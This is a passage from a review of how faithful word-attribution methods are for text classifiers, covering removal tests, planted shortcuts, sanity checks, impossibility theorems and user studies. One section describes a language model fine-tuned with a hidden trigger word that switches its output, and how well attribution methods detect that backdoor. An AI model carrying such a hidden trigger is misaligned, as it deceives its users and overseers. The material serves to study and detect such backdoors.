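Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, describe the existing formulas. They use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical probability distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let D be the distance between the model's outputs for the full and the perturbed text, and D₀ the distance when every embedding is zero. Then

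soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀, if tokens stay with probability s

soft comprehensiveness = D / D₀, if tokens stay with probability 1 − s,

where s is a token's score. Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan point out that these scores depend on how many words the perturbation keeps. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both methods rank the words the same way, but the perturbation keeps 1.5 words on average with the first and 1.07 with the second. The first method will tend to get a better soft sufficiency score simply because more of the text remains.

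The correction raises each method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. For π = 0.5, α is 1 for the first method and 0.5 for the second, which makes the two sets of scores identical. The analyst repeats the test for targets between 0 and 1 and compares whole curves. Good sufficiency at a small π means that a few words carry most of the evidence.

The correction makes the comparison fairer, but the perturbed texts are still unlike the model's training data. In the version that Huang and Chan describe, each random draw sets whole embeddings to zero. Zeroing embeddings greatly reduced BERT's accuracy in the experiment by Hase and colleagues. Huang and Chan also offer a variant that freezes the attention weights computed for the full text. Removing a word then removes its content but leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the variant measures only part of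 the word's effect.

Their experiments on Llama and Mistral models included their new attribution method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention. It did well on corrected comprehensiveness, but no method dominated on corrected sufficiency.

### Rewriting the text

Another remedy is to replace the important words with others that keep the text fluent. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) train a second language model, the editor, to fill masked positions so that the text fits a requested label. They mask the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest and ask the editor for a text with the opposite label (or, with more than two labels, the runner-up). If the classifier's prediction doesn't change, they mask another 10%, up to 50%. They rate the attribution method that needs the least masking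 as the most faithful.

The classifiers were two versions of the language model Gemma, one fine-tuned for the task and the other a general instruction-following model. A text counted as out-of-distribution if the classifier assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. The table gives the share of such texts when KernelSHAP chose the words in short review sentences.

| Treatment of the chosen words | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
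|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by the smallest editor | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Delete | 0.6% | 81.4% |
| Replace with the mask token | 0.0% | 98.5% |
| Replace with the unknown-word token | 1.3% | 99.8% |
| Hide from attention | 0% | 74.1% |

For the instruction-following model, rewriting solved the problem almost completely. The low figures for the fine-tuned model are harder to interpret. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh see them as evidence of resilience, but they also say that fine-tuning weakens the general knowledge of language that a model needs to detect odd text. A model that no longer detects broken sentences may still classify them badly.

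With the fine-tuned model and the smallest editor, the average masking needed was 33.5% for the gradient norm, 35.5% for leave-one-out, 44.1% for KernelSHAP, 44.6% for random tokens and 45.7% for Integrated Gradients. The differences were smaller for the instruction-following model, and on news topics no method consistently beat random tokens.

These results don't show that the gradient norm is more faithful in general. Rewriting tests where new words could change the prediction, and the gradient norm measures this kind of sensitivity. KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients instead measure what the existing words contribute relative to a baseline. Integrated Gradients also used only five points on its path. Finally, an editor can reverse a review by replacing an unimportant word with a strong one, so a successful rewrite doesn't prove that the replaced words mattered.

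### Fine-tuning on incomplete texts

An analyst can also train the model to handle incomplete texts instead of repairing them. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text with 50% to 95% of its tokens removed at random. Accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but the models became more robust to random removal, by up to 22.9 points of accuracy. The method of removal made almost no difference.

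The training also changed the ERASER scores. Hase and colleagues tried a crude explainer, random search, which tests many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score. On a set of yes/no questions, its comprehensiveness averaged 56 points with ordinary models and 32 with models trained on incomplete texts. They think the scores differ because it is easier to find a set of words whose removal drives the model's confidence to an extreme when the inputs are unfamiliar.

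Random search also beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, and the paper's more refined search did better still. Such searches optimise the test score directly. A set of words that produces a confident prediction on its own isn't necessarily the set the model used to classify the whole text, so an explanation can score very well and still be misleading.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) also fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts missing, but it limits how much the test can remove. If the copy was fine-tuned with up to 10% of tokens missing, the test never removes more than 10%. Suppose a 200-token text has a 50-token rationale and the analyst plans to remove a random half of it. The limit reduces the removal from 25 tokens to 20. The test then compares the copy's accuracy before and after removal. One copy works for every attribution method,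 while ROAR needs new models for each. ROAR's masks can also reveal the label, which random masks can't.

Zheng and colleagues checked F-Fidelity by adding increasing amounts of noise to an attribution method's output, so that they knew the correct order of the versions. F-Fidelity recovered this order better than earlier tests did on images, time series and text. Plain removal sometimes rated random scores above ones that matched the known evidence. The experiment shows that F-Fidelity can detect noise, which is easier than judging which of two different methods, such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, is more faithful.

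The limit is a drawback for long reviews, because if a review contains twenty separate signs of a positive opinion, removing a few may not change the prediction. The copy, like ROAR's new models, may also rely on different words from the model that people use.

### ICE: random words as a control

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and, as a control, compares each text's rationale with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. It treats the rationale and the random sets the same way, so general damage from removing words affects both. The win rate is the share of random sets that the rationale beats.

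The comparison uses a normalised form of sufficiency:

retention = [s(rationale) − s(empty)] / [s(full text) − s(empty)],

where s is the model's score for the prediction. In their example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for "positive". With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, and with no text it is 0.50. The retention is (0.72 − 0.50) / (0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79, so the two words preserve 79% of the signal. If they beat 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

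The 79% needs to be compared with the results for the random sets, because random words might preserve just as much. Even so, outperforming 92% of the random sets is modest evidence for a single text. If the other four sets do at least as well as the rationale, the paper's formula gives a p-value of (1 + 4) / 51, or about 0.10.

Basu and Chakraborty repeat the test with the other words replaced instead of deleted. The replacements come from other texts in the dataset, after a filter has excluded words that indicate a label. In the example, the input becomes "gorgeous a seductive an", the score falls to 0.61 and the retention to 0.39, and the win rate is 68%. The same rationale looks considerably weaker. (The paper calls this result "weakly faithful", although its own threshold for "faithful" is 60%.)

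The main experiment tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 500 texts from each of four English datasets. The rationale was the top 20% of tokens. The table gives the win rates under deletion, with attention first and gradients second.

| Model | Short review sentences | Full reviews | e-SNLI | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 60.6 / 56.0 | 44.0 / 42.6 | 64.0 / 29.5 | 70.8 / 48.7 |
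| LFM2 | 45.4 / 41.8 | 50.3 / 54.0 | 66.6 / 45.3 | 57.0 / 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 | 53.2 / 42.4 | 71.3 / 68.6 | 86.4 / 83.7 | 56.0 / 44.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 53.2 / 46.0 | 52.5 / 47.4 | 85.2 / 97.2 | 47.5 / 42.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 68.4 / 55.4 | 94.9 / 91.4 | 77.3 / 53.9 | 62.2 / 55.1 |
| Mistral | 57.5 / 47.4 | 83.8 / 78.4 | 71.1 / 50.7 | 51.7 / 60.7 |
| DeepSeek | 62.2 / 40.5 | 84.6 / 70.2 | 63.7 / 55.2 | 49.4 / 39.1 |

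In 18 of the 56 settings, the win rate was below 50%, so the highlighted words did worse than random ones. Fourteen of these settings used gradients and four used attention. Some of these results may be due to chance, because half of them lie between 45% and 50%, and the confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty report for other settings extend up to 5.5 points either way. In the clearest failures, gradients gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the text. For the example sentence, they selected "a" but none of the adjectives, and that selection lost to every random set under both treatments.

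Attention beat gradients in 25 of the 28 comparisons. ICE tests only whether the chosen words are enough on their own, which may explain why this result seems to contradict earlier evidence for gradients. Attention also did better than gradients on sufficiency in most of the ERASER datasets, but lost every comparison on comprehensiveness. A test that removed the top words might therefore favour gradients again.

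Replacing words instead of deleting them changed some results substantially. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention's win rate fell from 86.4% to 42.6%, while the rate for gradients stayed at about 83%. On full reviews, attention's rate for the same model rose from 71.3% to 91.8%. Most differences were far smaller, with a median gap of 1.7 points on short texts. In five of 28 settings, switching from deletion to replacement moved attention's rate across 55%, the threshold Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. They recommend reporting results for both deletion and replacement and treating any gap as uncertainty about the attribution.

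The two treatments can agree and still share a fault. "Gorgeous a seductive an" is hardly more natural than "gorgeous seductive", although Basu and Chakraborty describe replacement as a way to keep inputs in-distribution. Some of the models were also poor classifiers. With the standard prompt, GPT-2 classified only 31% of the e-SNLI pairs correctly, which is no better than chance with three labels, so its attributions there explain little more than guesses. In a separate test of prompts, rewording the question raised the win rate of gradients from 14.7% to 68.6%.

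A high average also doesn't guarantee that a particular heatmap is better than chance. In a further test on BERT, Basu and Chakraborty counted the texts on which each method was significantly better than random. On short review sentences, LIME was significantly better for 11.4% of texts, and attention, gradients and Integrated Gradients for none. On full reviews, gradients were significantly better for 57.4% of texts, attention for 33.2%, and LIME and Integrated Gradients for none. On the remaining three datasets, no method was significantly better for any text.

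Basu and Chakraborty also compared ICE with ERASER's comprehensiveness on explanations that select steps of a model's written reasoning. The two methods gave different results in 44% of 120 settings, and ERASER's result was the favourable one in 92% of those cases. In one setting, comprehensiveness was 0.95 although the chosen steps beat only 19% of random sets. But Basu and Chakraborty chose the pass mark of 0.5 for ERASER themselves, and DeYoung and colleagues had already published random baselines alongside their scores. ICE improves on this by making the random comparison for each text, so an analyst can judge how unusual the result is.

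### Models trained to read masked text

The remaining approach is to train the model for removal tests before anyone uses it. In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tune RoBERTa, leaving half the texts in each batch intact. For each of the other texts, they draw a masking rate between 0% and 100% and mask that share of the tokens at random. The classifier is therefore trained on texts with any proportion of tokens masked. Unlike F-Fidelity's copy, it is also the model that makes the predictions.

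The removal test works like Recursive ROAR without the retraining. The analyst masks the top-scoring tokens, recomputes the scores on the masked text, masks more tokens and compares the results with those from random masking. At each step, a statistical test compares the model's hidden states with those for randomly masked validation texts. This test can show that an input is unfamiliar to the model, but the researchers acknowledge that passing it doesn't prove the input is familiar.

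In experiments on 16 datasets with nine ways of scoring tokens, the method did not reduce performance on intact texts. Masking-based scores were generally more faithful than gradient-based ones. The test is also quick enough to use in a search for the masking order that gives the best result. An explanation found this way, like those found by the searches of Hase and colleagues, is only as good as the test used to choose it.

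This approach can't audit a model that was already trained without masking. Masked training may also change which words a model uses. If "great" is often masked during training, the classifier may learn to rely more on "liked", so a heatmap that is accurate for that classifier may be wrong for one trained on the same reviews without masking.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* applies the idea to the initial training of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model. The model learns by reconstructing texts with randomly masked tokens, so its inputs include the mask token from the start. Its word scores are leave-one-out scores that measure the change in the target token's logit when a word is masked instead of deleted.

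Masked training addresses validity, the paper's condition that the changes used in a test must be familiar to the model. Its other condition for faithfulness, agreement, requires that

|actual change in the logit − change predicted from the scores| ≤ ξ

for every change in a stated family, where ξ is the tolerance. Steerling's scores agree perfectly if the family contains only the masking of single words, because each score is the measured effect of doing exactly that. Larger changes are harder to predict, as the toy model shows if masking works like deletion. The effects in the table are the logit for "positive" with the full text minus the same logit after masking.

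| Words masked in "not good" | Actual effect | Predicted by leave-one-out | Predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| "not" | −3.5 | −3.5 | −2 |
| Both | −1.5 | −4.5 | −1.5 |

The largest error is 3 for leave-one-out and 1.5 for Shapley values. The best possible scores, 0 for "good" and −2.5 for "not", are wrong by 1 in every row, so no attribution with one score per word can meet a tolerance below 1 here. Using only valid inputs doesn't help, because the error comes from the interaction between the words and not from unfamiliar inputs.

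A model that learned during training to fill in masked words may also treat a masked position as an unknown word instead of an absent one. If "not" is masked in "The film was not good", the model might predict "very" in its place. The score for "not" would then measure the difference between "not" and the words the model predicts there, rather than the effect of deleting "not".

Steerling's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This comparison doesn't show how much masked training alone affects performance, because Steerling also has extra components that link its predictions to named concepts. Guide Labs, the model's developer, wrote the definition of faithfulness, designed the model to satisfy it and reported the comparison, so it has an interest in showing that interpretability reduces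 performance only slightly. Its team includes Andreas Madsen, the first author of the work on masked fine-tuning.

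## Do attribution methods find the right words when the answer is known?

With removal tests, researchers have to infer which words a classifier uses from how its predictions change when words are removed. They can also set up cases where they know the important words in advance, then check whether an attribution method finds them.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) give an example of why developers need such a check. They used four methods to explain one BERT prediction for a film review. The gradient norm gave "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient times input and LIME gave it the lowest, and Integrated Gradients put it in between. A developer couldn't tell from these results whether the classifier links certain names to a label.

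### Planted shortcuts

A shortcut is a rule that works on the training data but not in general. Some sentiment classifiers, for example, largely ignore the text of a review that contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". Bastings and colleagues planted artificial shortcuts in real datasets:

1. **Create examples.** They copied texts from a dataset, inserted artificial tokens at random positions and set each label by a rule about those tokens. The new examples made the dataset 20% larger.
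2. **Train two models.** One learned from the enlarged dataset and the other from the original.
3. **Check that the first model learned the rule.** On new texts that all contain the tokens, it should be right almost every time, while the second model should do no better than chance.
4. **Score the attributions.** If a text has k planted tokens, precision is the share of them among the method's k highest-scoring tokens.

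They used three rules. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token counts only if another special token is also present. In the third, two tokens appear together and whichever comes first determines the label. For the two-token rules, they put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that neither token was informative alone.

The models were BERT and an LSTM, and the texts were short review sentences, full-length reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Models trained with the shortcut correctly classified at least 99.7% of the test texts that contained it, while those trained without it correctly classified 50%. The table gives precision on the short sentences, where random scores would reach roughly 0.05 to 0.1.

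| Method | BERT: one token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair | LSTM: one token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Average slope | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
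| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The gradient norm found nearly every planted token in BERT but only about half of those in the LSTM's two-token rules. Gradient times input worked much better for the LSTM than for BERT. A method could do well on the simplest rule and poorly on another. On full-length reviews, gradient times input scored 1.00 for the LSTM on the one-token rule but 0.35 on the token-in-context rule.

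Small configuration changes mattered as much as the choice of method. The first two rows use the same slopes, but the average lets positive and negative slopes cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used averages, found single-token shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time. For BERT on full-length reviews with one planted token, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 with a mask baseline and 0.28 with a padding baseline. On the toxicity data, explaining the probability instead of the logit reduced Integrated Gradients' precision from 0.69 to 0.27. Using 1,000 points on the path instead of 100 made little difference. LIME improved with more samples, up to about 1,000.

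For BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input in all nine combinations of dataset and rule. A likely reason is that BERT normalises each token's vector before the first attention layer, so both methods rank products that are close to zero.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for finding simple token combinations in BERT. Their evidence for that task is good, although it comes from one training run per setting. The gradient norm has no sign, which doesn't matter here because the planted tokens fully determine the label. In an ordinary review, the analyst also wants to know which words count against the prediction. Real shortcuts are usually familiar words that predict the label imperfectly, and a classifier may combine many of them.

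### Text mosaics

*TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) leaves the classifier unchanged and builds the known answer into the input. Its text mosaics join two or four texts in random order. Half of the texts come from the class being explained and half from other classes, and the classifier labels each one correctly on its own. Evidence for the class should therefore lie in the texts from that class, and evidence against it in the others.

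The TextFocus score is the share of the total attribution, ignoring sign, that is positive in sentences of the class being explained or negative in sentences of another class. Suppose we explain the class "positive". In a positive sentence, the positive scores average 0.6 per token and the negative scores average −0.1. In a negative sentence, the positive scores average 0.1 and the negative scores average −0.4. The TextFocus score is then (0.6 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.83. Random attributions score about 0.5.

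The researchers tested versions of DistilBERT on three datasets. Integrated Gradients with an unknown-word baseline scored 0.92 on short review sentences, 0.83 on full-length reviews and 0.94 on tweets labelled by emotion. LIME scored 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85. The other four methods, including gradient times input and the average slope, scored close to 0.5. The average slope had also failed on planted shortcuts, where the gradient norm did best for BERT. The researchers did not test the gradient norm on these three datasets.

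Mosaics use a real classifier and real sentences, but few reviews switch between unrelated opinions as mosaics do. Mariotti and colleagues checked whether this distorts the scores by repeating one sentence several times in a mosaic. The ranking of its words stayed similar from copy to copy, with an average overlap of about 0.9 out of 1. A more basic limit is that the known answer identifies sentences, not words, so an attribution that credits "the" instead of "superb" in a positive sentence still gets a perfect score.

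*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) used an earlier version of the idea and also found that results depend on the network. The word ranked highest by gradient norm came from the right part of a mixed newsgroup document 79% of the time for a convolutional network, but only 25% of the time for an LSTM.

### Models with known mechanisms

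Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, set the weights of small networks by hand, so they know exactly what each network computes. Most of these networks process tables of numbers, and each isolates one kind of behaviour, such as a weighted sum or a logical "and".

When features interact, even a fully known mechanism doesn't determine the right scores. Lee and colleagues calculate the expected scores by removing two interacting features in an order that depends on the type of network. They remove a feature first if it cancels the other, and second if it changes the other's weight. The phrase "not good" in the toy model could fit either description. The first rule gives "good" a score of 2 and the second gives −1, while the Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.5. Exact Shapley values would therefore count as wrong under either rule, so some of the benchmark's error figures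 reflect its choice of convention rather than a fault in the method.

The benchmark is more convincing as a test of software. It exposed a mistake in how the popular Captum library implements DeepLIFT, a method that passes differences from a baseline backwards through the network. Irrelevant features should get no attribution, but a measure of how much they got was 62.9 with the library's default and 0 after a correction.

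Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter language model to answer with a single Chinese character whenever the prompt contains "Bumfuzzle". They made a mild and a strong version. The table gives roughly the share of the attribution that fell on this trigger word, where 1 is ideal.

| Method | Mild version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.06 | 0.67 |
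| LIME | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.01 | 0.04 |

Leave-one-out has an advantage here because a single word switches the model's behaviour. The strong version also doesn't represent a normal model well: it solved only 8% of school mathematics problems, compared with about 50% for the mild version and the original. On the mild version, every method gave most of the credit to other words, even though the trigger worked reliably. This may be because the model reads such a rare word as several tokens and still recognises it when one is missing.

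### Random weights and repeated training

Sanity checks compare attributions across models whose relationship is known, so they don't require a known answer. If someone replaces a classifier's trained weights with random numbers, the attributions should change. If two classifiers behave almost identically, their attributions should be similar.

In the *TextFocus* experiments, Integrated Gradients passed the first check because its average score fell from 0.91 to 0.51 when Mariotti and colleagues randomised the model.

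In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) applied both checks to four encoders, including BERT and RoBERTa, on four datasets. They compared the top 25% of tokens using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. Identical sets score 1 and random sets score about 0.14. The table gives averages over the 16 encoder-dataset pairs.

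| Method | Two trained models | Trained and randomised model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

The gradient norm's top tokens for a trained model matched those for a randomised model as well as they matched those for a second trained model. SHAP clearly distinguished the two cases. But the researchers kept the trained model's encoder and randomised only the layers above it, so some overlap is reasonable.

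They also count it as a failure that attributions for the randomised model beat random rankings in removal tests. This objection is weaker, because a model with random weights still depends on some words more than others, and a faithful method should find those words.

The similarities between trained models are also hard to interpret. The two models differed only in the random starting weights of their upper layers, and agreed on most predictions. But one could rely on "great" and the other on "superb", and a faithful method would then give them different explanations. Zafar and colleagues mention redundant words as a possible cause of such differences. Scoring sentences instead of tokens often makes the explanations more similar. In *More Than Words*, Zafar and colleagues found that two BERT models had identical sets of top sentences for 53% of full-length reviews.

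*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states this problem as a theorem and gives a computer-checked proof. Suppose two equally good models rank "great" and "superb" in opposite orders. A single ranking for both models must contradict one of them unless it leaves the two words tied. A ranking therefore can't match each model, stay the same across models and order every pair of words all at once.

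The conflict disappears if training always produces the same model. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) found that explanations of French news classifiers varied with the random choices in training. A logistic regression on simple text features always gave identical explanations and was only slightly less accurate. An analyst using a neural classifier can at least retrain it several times before concluding that a highlighted word matters for the task in general.

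### What disagreement between methods shows

Attribution methods also often disagree about a single model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna et al., 2022) compared six methods and found such disagreements. It also surveyed data scientists and found that they had no principled way to choose between conflicting explanations.

When attribution methods disagree, either at least two of them measure different things or at least one has failed, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which. For example, leave-one-out and Shapley values disagree about "good" in the toy model, although neither has failed. Methods that agree can also be wrong. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline had identical precision on BERT's planted shortcuts, and both did badly.

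Rank correlation can also exaggerate how much attribution methods disagree. In one review sentence from *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022), almost all methods highlighted "technically", but their average rank correlation was only 0.01, because rank correlation gives unimportant words as much weight as important ones. *Order in the Court* (2021) concludes that rank correlation can't measure the quality of an attribution unless the true ranking is known.

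### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attributions can't reliably predict what happens when a feature changes. Their theorem has three conditions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Linear here means that if the model adds up separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients satisfy both properties.
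- **The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest.** The analyst wants to know how the output behaves when the feature moves within some range around its present value.
- **The model could have many shapes outside that range.** The possible models must include functions made of straight segments, which ReLU networks can produce.

If a model f has only one feature, with input x = 2 and baseline 0, every attribution method that satisfies completeness gives that feature a score of f(2) − f(0).

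| Model | Behaviour near x = 2 | f(0) | f(2) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: x/2 everywhere | rises | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B: x up to 1.5, then 3 − x | falls | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C: x/2 from 1.5 upwards, a falling line before that | rises | 5 | 1 | −4 |

An analyst who sees only the score of 1 can't tell whether raising x would raise the output. If the analyst answers "rises" with probability p, the answer is right for model A with probability p and for model B with probability 1 − p. The average across the two models is always 1/2, the same as random guessing. Model C behaves like A near the input but gets a very different score because it differs from A near the baseline.

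The general proof constructs such pairs for any two behaviours the analyst wants to tell apart. With many features, it uses models that depend on only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case.

The scores in the table correctly measure how far the output is from its value at the baseline, but that is a different question from the local one. Bilodeau and colleagues name two practical tasks that require answering the local question: advising someone which way to change a feature, and finding out whether a model is sensitive to a feature it should ignore.

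The theorem concerns the worst case, so attribution methods could do better on real models. In one simple family of curves, however, the sign of the score was wrong for between 25% and 50% of randomly drawn models. In experiments with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance on almost every task. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

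None of these experiments used text. The proof assumes features that vary continuously, and Bilodeau and colleagues say it extends to discrete features with more than a few values. A word that is either present or absent has only two values. The closest parallel in text is replacing a word. Thousands of other words could replace "good", and a score relative to an empty text doesn't indicate what effect each would have. Scores can also mislead about the effect of deleting a word, because words interact, as in "not good".

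### Asking the model directly

Several options remain despite the theorem. All the usual methods work for linear models. A gradient correctly describes the effect of very small changes to the input, and here it would distinguish model A (slope 0.5) from model B (slope −1). For larger changes, the analyst can make the change and look at the output.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove how well this works for detecting whether a model is sensitive to a feature. The analyst tries n random values of the feature within a distance δ and checks whether the output moves. The test never raises a false alarm. If the output can move by at least ε, the test detects this with a probability of at least

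1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ,

where L is the steepest slope the model can have. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries give a probability of 92%. The cost grows quickly when several features change together, and a similar question about ten features takes about 20,000 queries.

The developer who wondered about "eastwood" could likewise replace it with other names in many reviews and compare the outputs. This answers the question without an attribution method, but only a developer who already suspects names would think to try it.

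### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can lead someone to suspect a spurious signal in the first place. They trained image classifiers on X-rays and dog photographs in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background marked one class. They also trained normal models that ignored these signals.

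When an image contained the tag, attributions for the shortcut model highlighted it. But attributions for the normal model tended to highlight it too, so a highlighted tag did not prove that the model used it. All the methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The median rating for a shortcut model was 4 without explanations. With gradient-based heatmaps it was 3, whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts, so the heatmaps made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. The median was 2 only among participants who knew about possible shortcuts and saw a different kind of explanation, which tests for named concepts.

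Text has the same problem. A heatmap can highlight only words that are in the prompt, so an analyst has to happen on a text containing "Bumfuzzle" to discover that trigger. Common shortcuts are easier to find, like the newsgroup header word that LIME exposed, which appeared in many of the training posts. An analyst could look at hundreds of heatmaps without seeing a rare trigger.

A reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues' own measurements are consistent with this. On images without the tag, heatmaps from shortcut and normal models were only weakly similar for three of the four attribution methods (0.32 to 0.42, where 1 means identical), so the shortcut had some effect on the heatmaps. But an investigator usually has no shortcut-free version of the model for comparison.

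## Do highlighted words help people predict or correct a model?

An attribution can be accurate but useless to the person reading it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* defines utility as how much an explanation helps people reach a goal, such as making better decisions. Utility differs from plausibility, since people may like an explanation that doesn't help them.

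### Agreement with human rationales

Researchers usually measure plausibility as the overlap between the words a method ranks highest and human rationales, which are the words annotators mark as justifying the correct label. If annotators mark four words and two of them are among the method's top five, precision is 2/5, recall is 2/4 and the F1 score is 0.44.

A high score can mislead because annotators mark the words that justify the label, which may not be the words the model used. The newsgroup classifier in the LIME paper relied on header words such as "Posting". Annotators would mark words about religion, so an attribution that correctly highlighted the header words would score close to zero, while one that wrongly highlighted "church" would score well. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable link between overlap with annotators' words and their ICE measure of faithfulness.

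### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is how well someone can predict a model's output on new inputs. Researchers measure what an explanation adds by comparing predictions made with and without it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used two versions of this test. In forward simulation, people study examples with explanations and then predict the model's output for other texts. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an edited version of the text.

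Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates and collected 2,166 responses, about half of them on short film reviews and the rest on a table of personal data. The students predicted the classifier's outputs before and after seeing explanations. In the forward test, the classifier was wrong on half the texts, so guessing the true label would not help. In the counterfactual test, half the edits changed its prediction.

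For the reviews, LIME raised accuracy by 1.0 percentage point from a baseline of about 63%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9 to +11. None of the five explanation methods clearly affected accuracy on text, though the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. For the personal data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 points.

One failure shows why a heatmap may not help. The classifier rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the students had to predict whether replacing three words would change the rating. The replacement did change it, but LIME had given each of the five words it listed a weight below 0.04 and assigned 0.91 to the constant term, so nothing in the explanation suggested that the replaced words mattered.

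Asking people to rate explanations can't replace this test. The students rated LIME highest of the five methods on text, at 4.8 out of 7, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct predictions.

### Changing the prediction, or the model

In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) asked participants to study a classifier that separates genuine from fake hotel reviews, then edit new reviews to lower its confidence in its original prediction. For a linear bag-of-words classifier, people who had seen the word weights lowered its confidence more than people who had seen no explanation. For BERT, popular explanations of single predictions did not help, but a list of word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT on the whole dataset did.

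This result favours global explanations for the task, because an editor needs to know which words will matter in the next review. A heatmap shows only which words mattered in the review it was made for.

People can sometimes also use word scores to improve the classifier. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier study in which participants did this over several rounds and raised the classifier's accuracy after deployment.

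### Trust without accuracy

The same review describes an experiment in which highlighted words increased people's trust in a model's predictions even when the experimenters had chosen the words at random. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on three datasets where the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong.

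In *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection* (2020), explanations did not significantly increase how often people agreed with the model. Participants who saw all the explanations estimated the model's accuracy at 50% on average, compared with 53% for those who saw none. The paper suggests that explanations helped people adjust their trust, but lower trust is an improvement only if people had trusted the model too much.

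Letting people correct the highlights may also reduce trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a text classifier that highlights five words in a textbook passage and lets participants replace or reorder them. An earlier experiment with images suggested that giving feedback can lower trust and perceived accuracy, perhaps because it makes errors more noticeable.

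Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to rate two kinds of explanation for a fake-review detector. One highlighted words using layer-wise relevance propagation, and the other was a short text written by a language model. Participants rated the written explanations higher for understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

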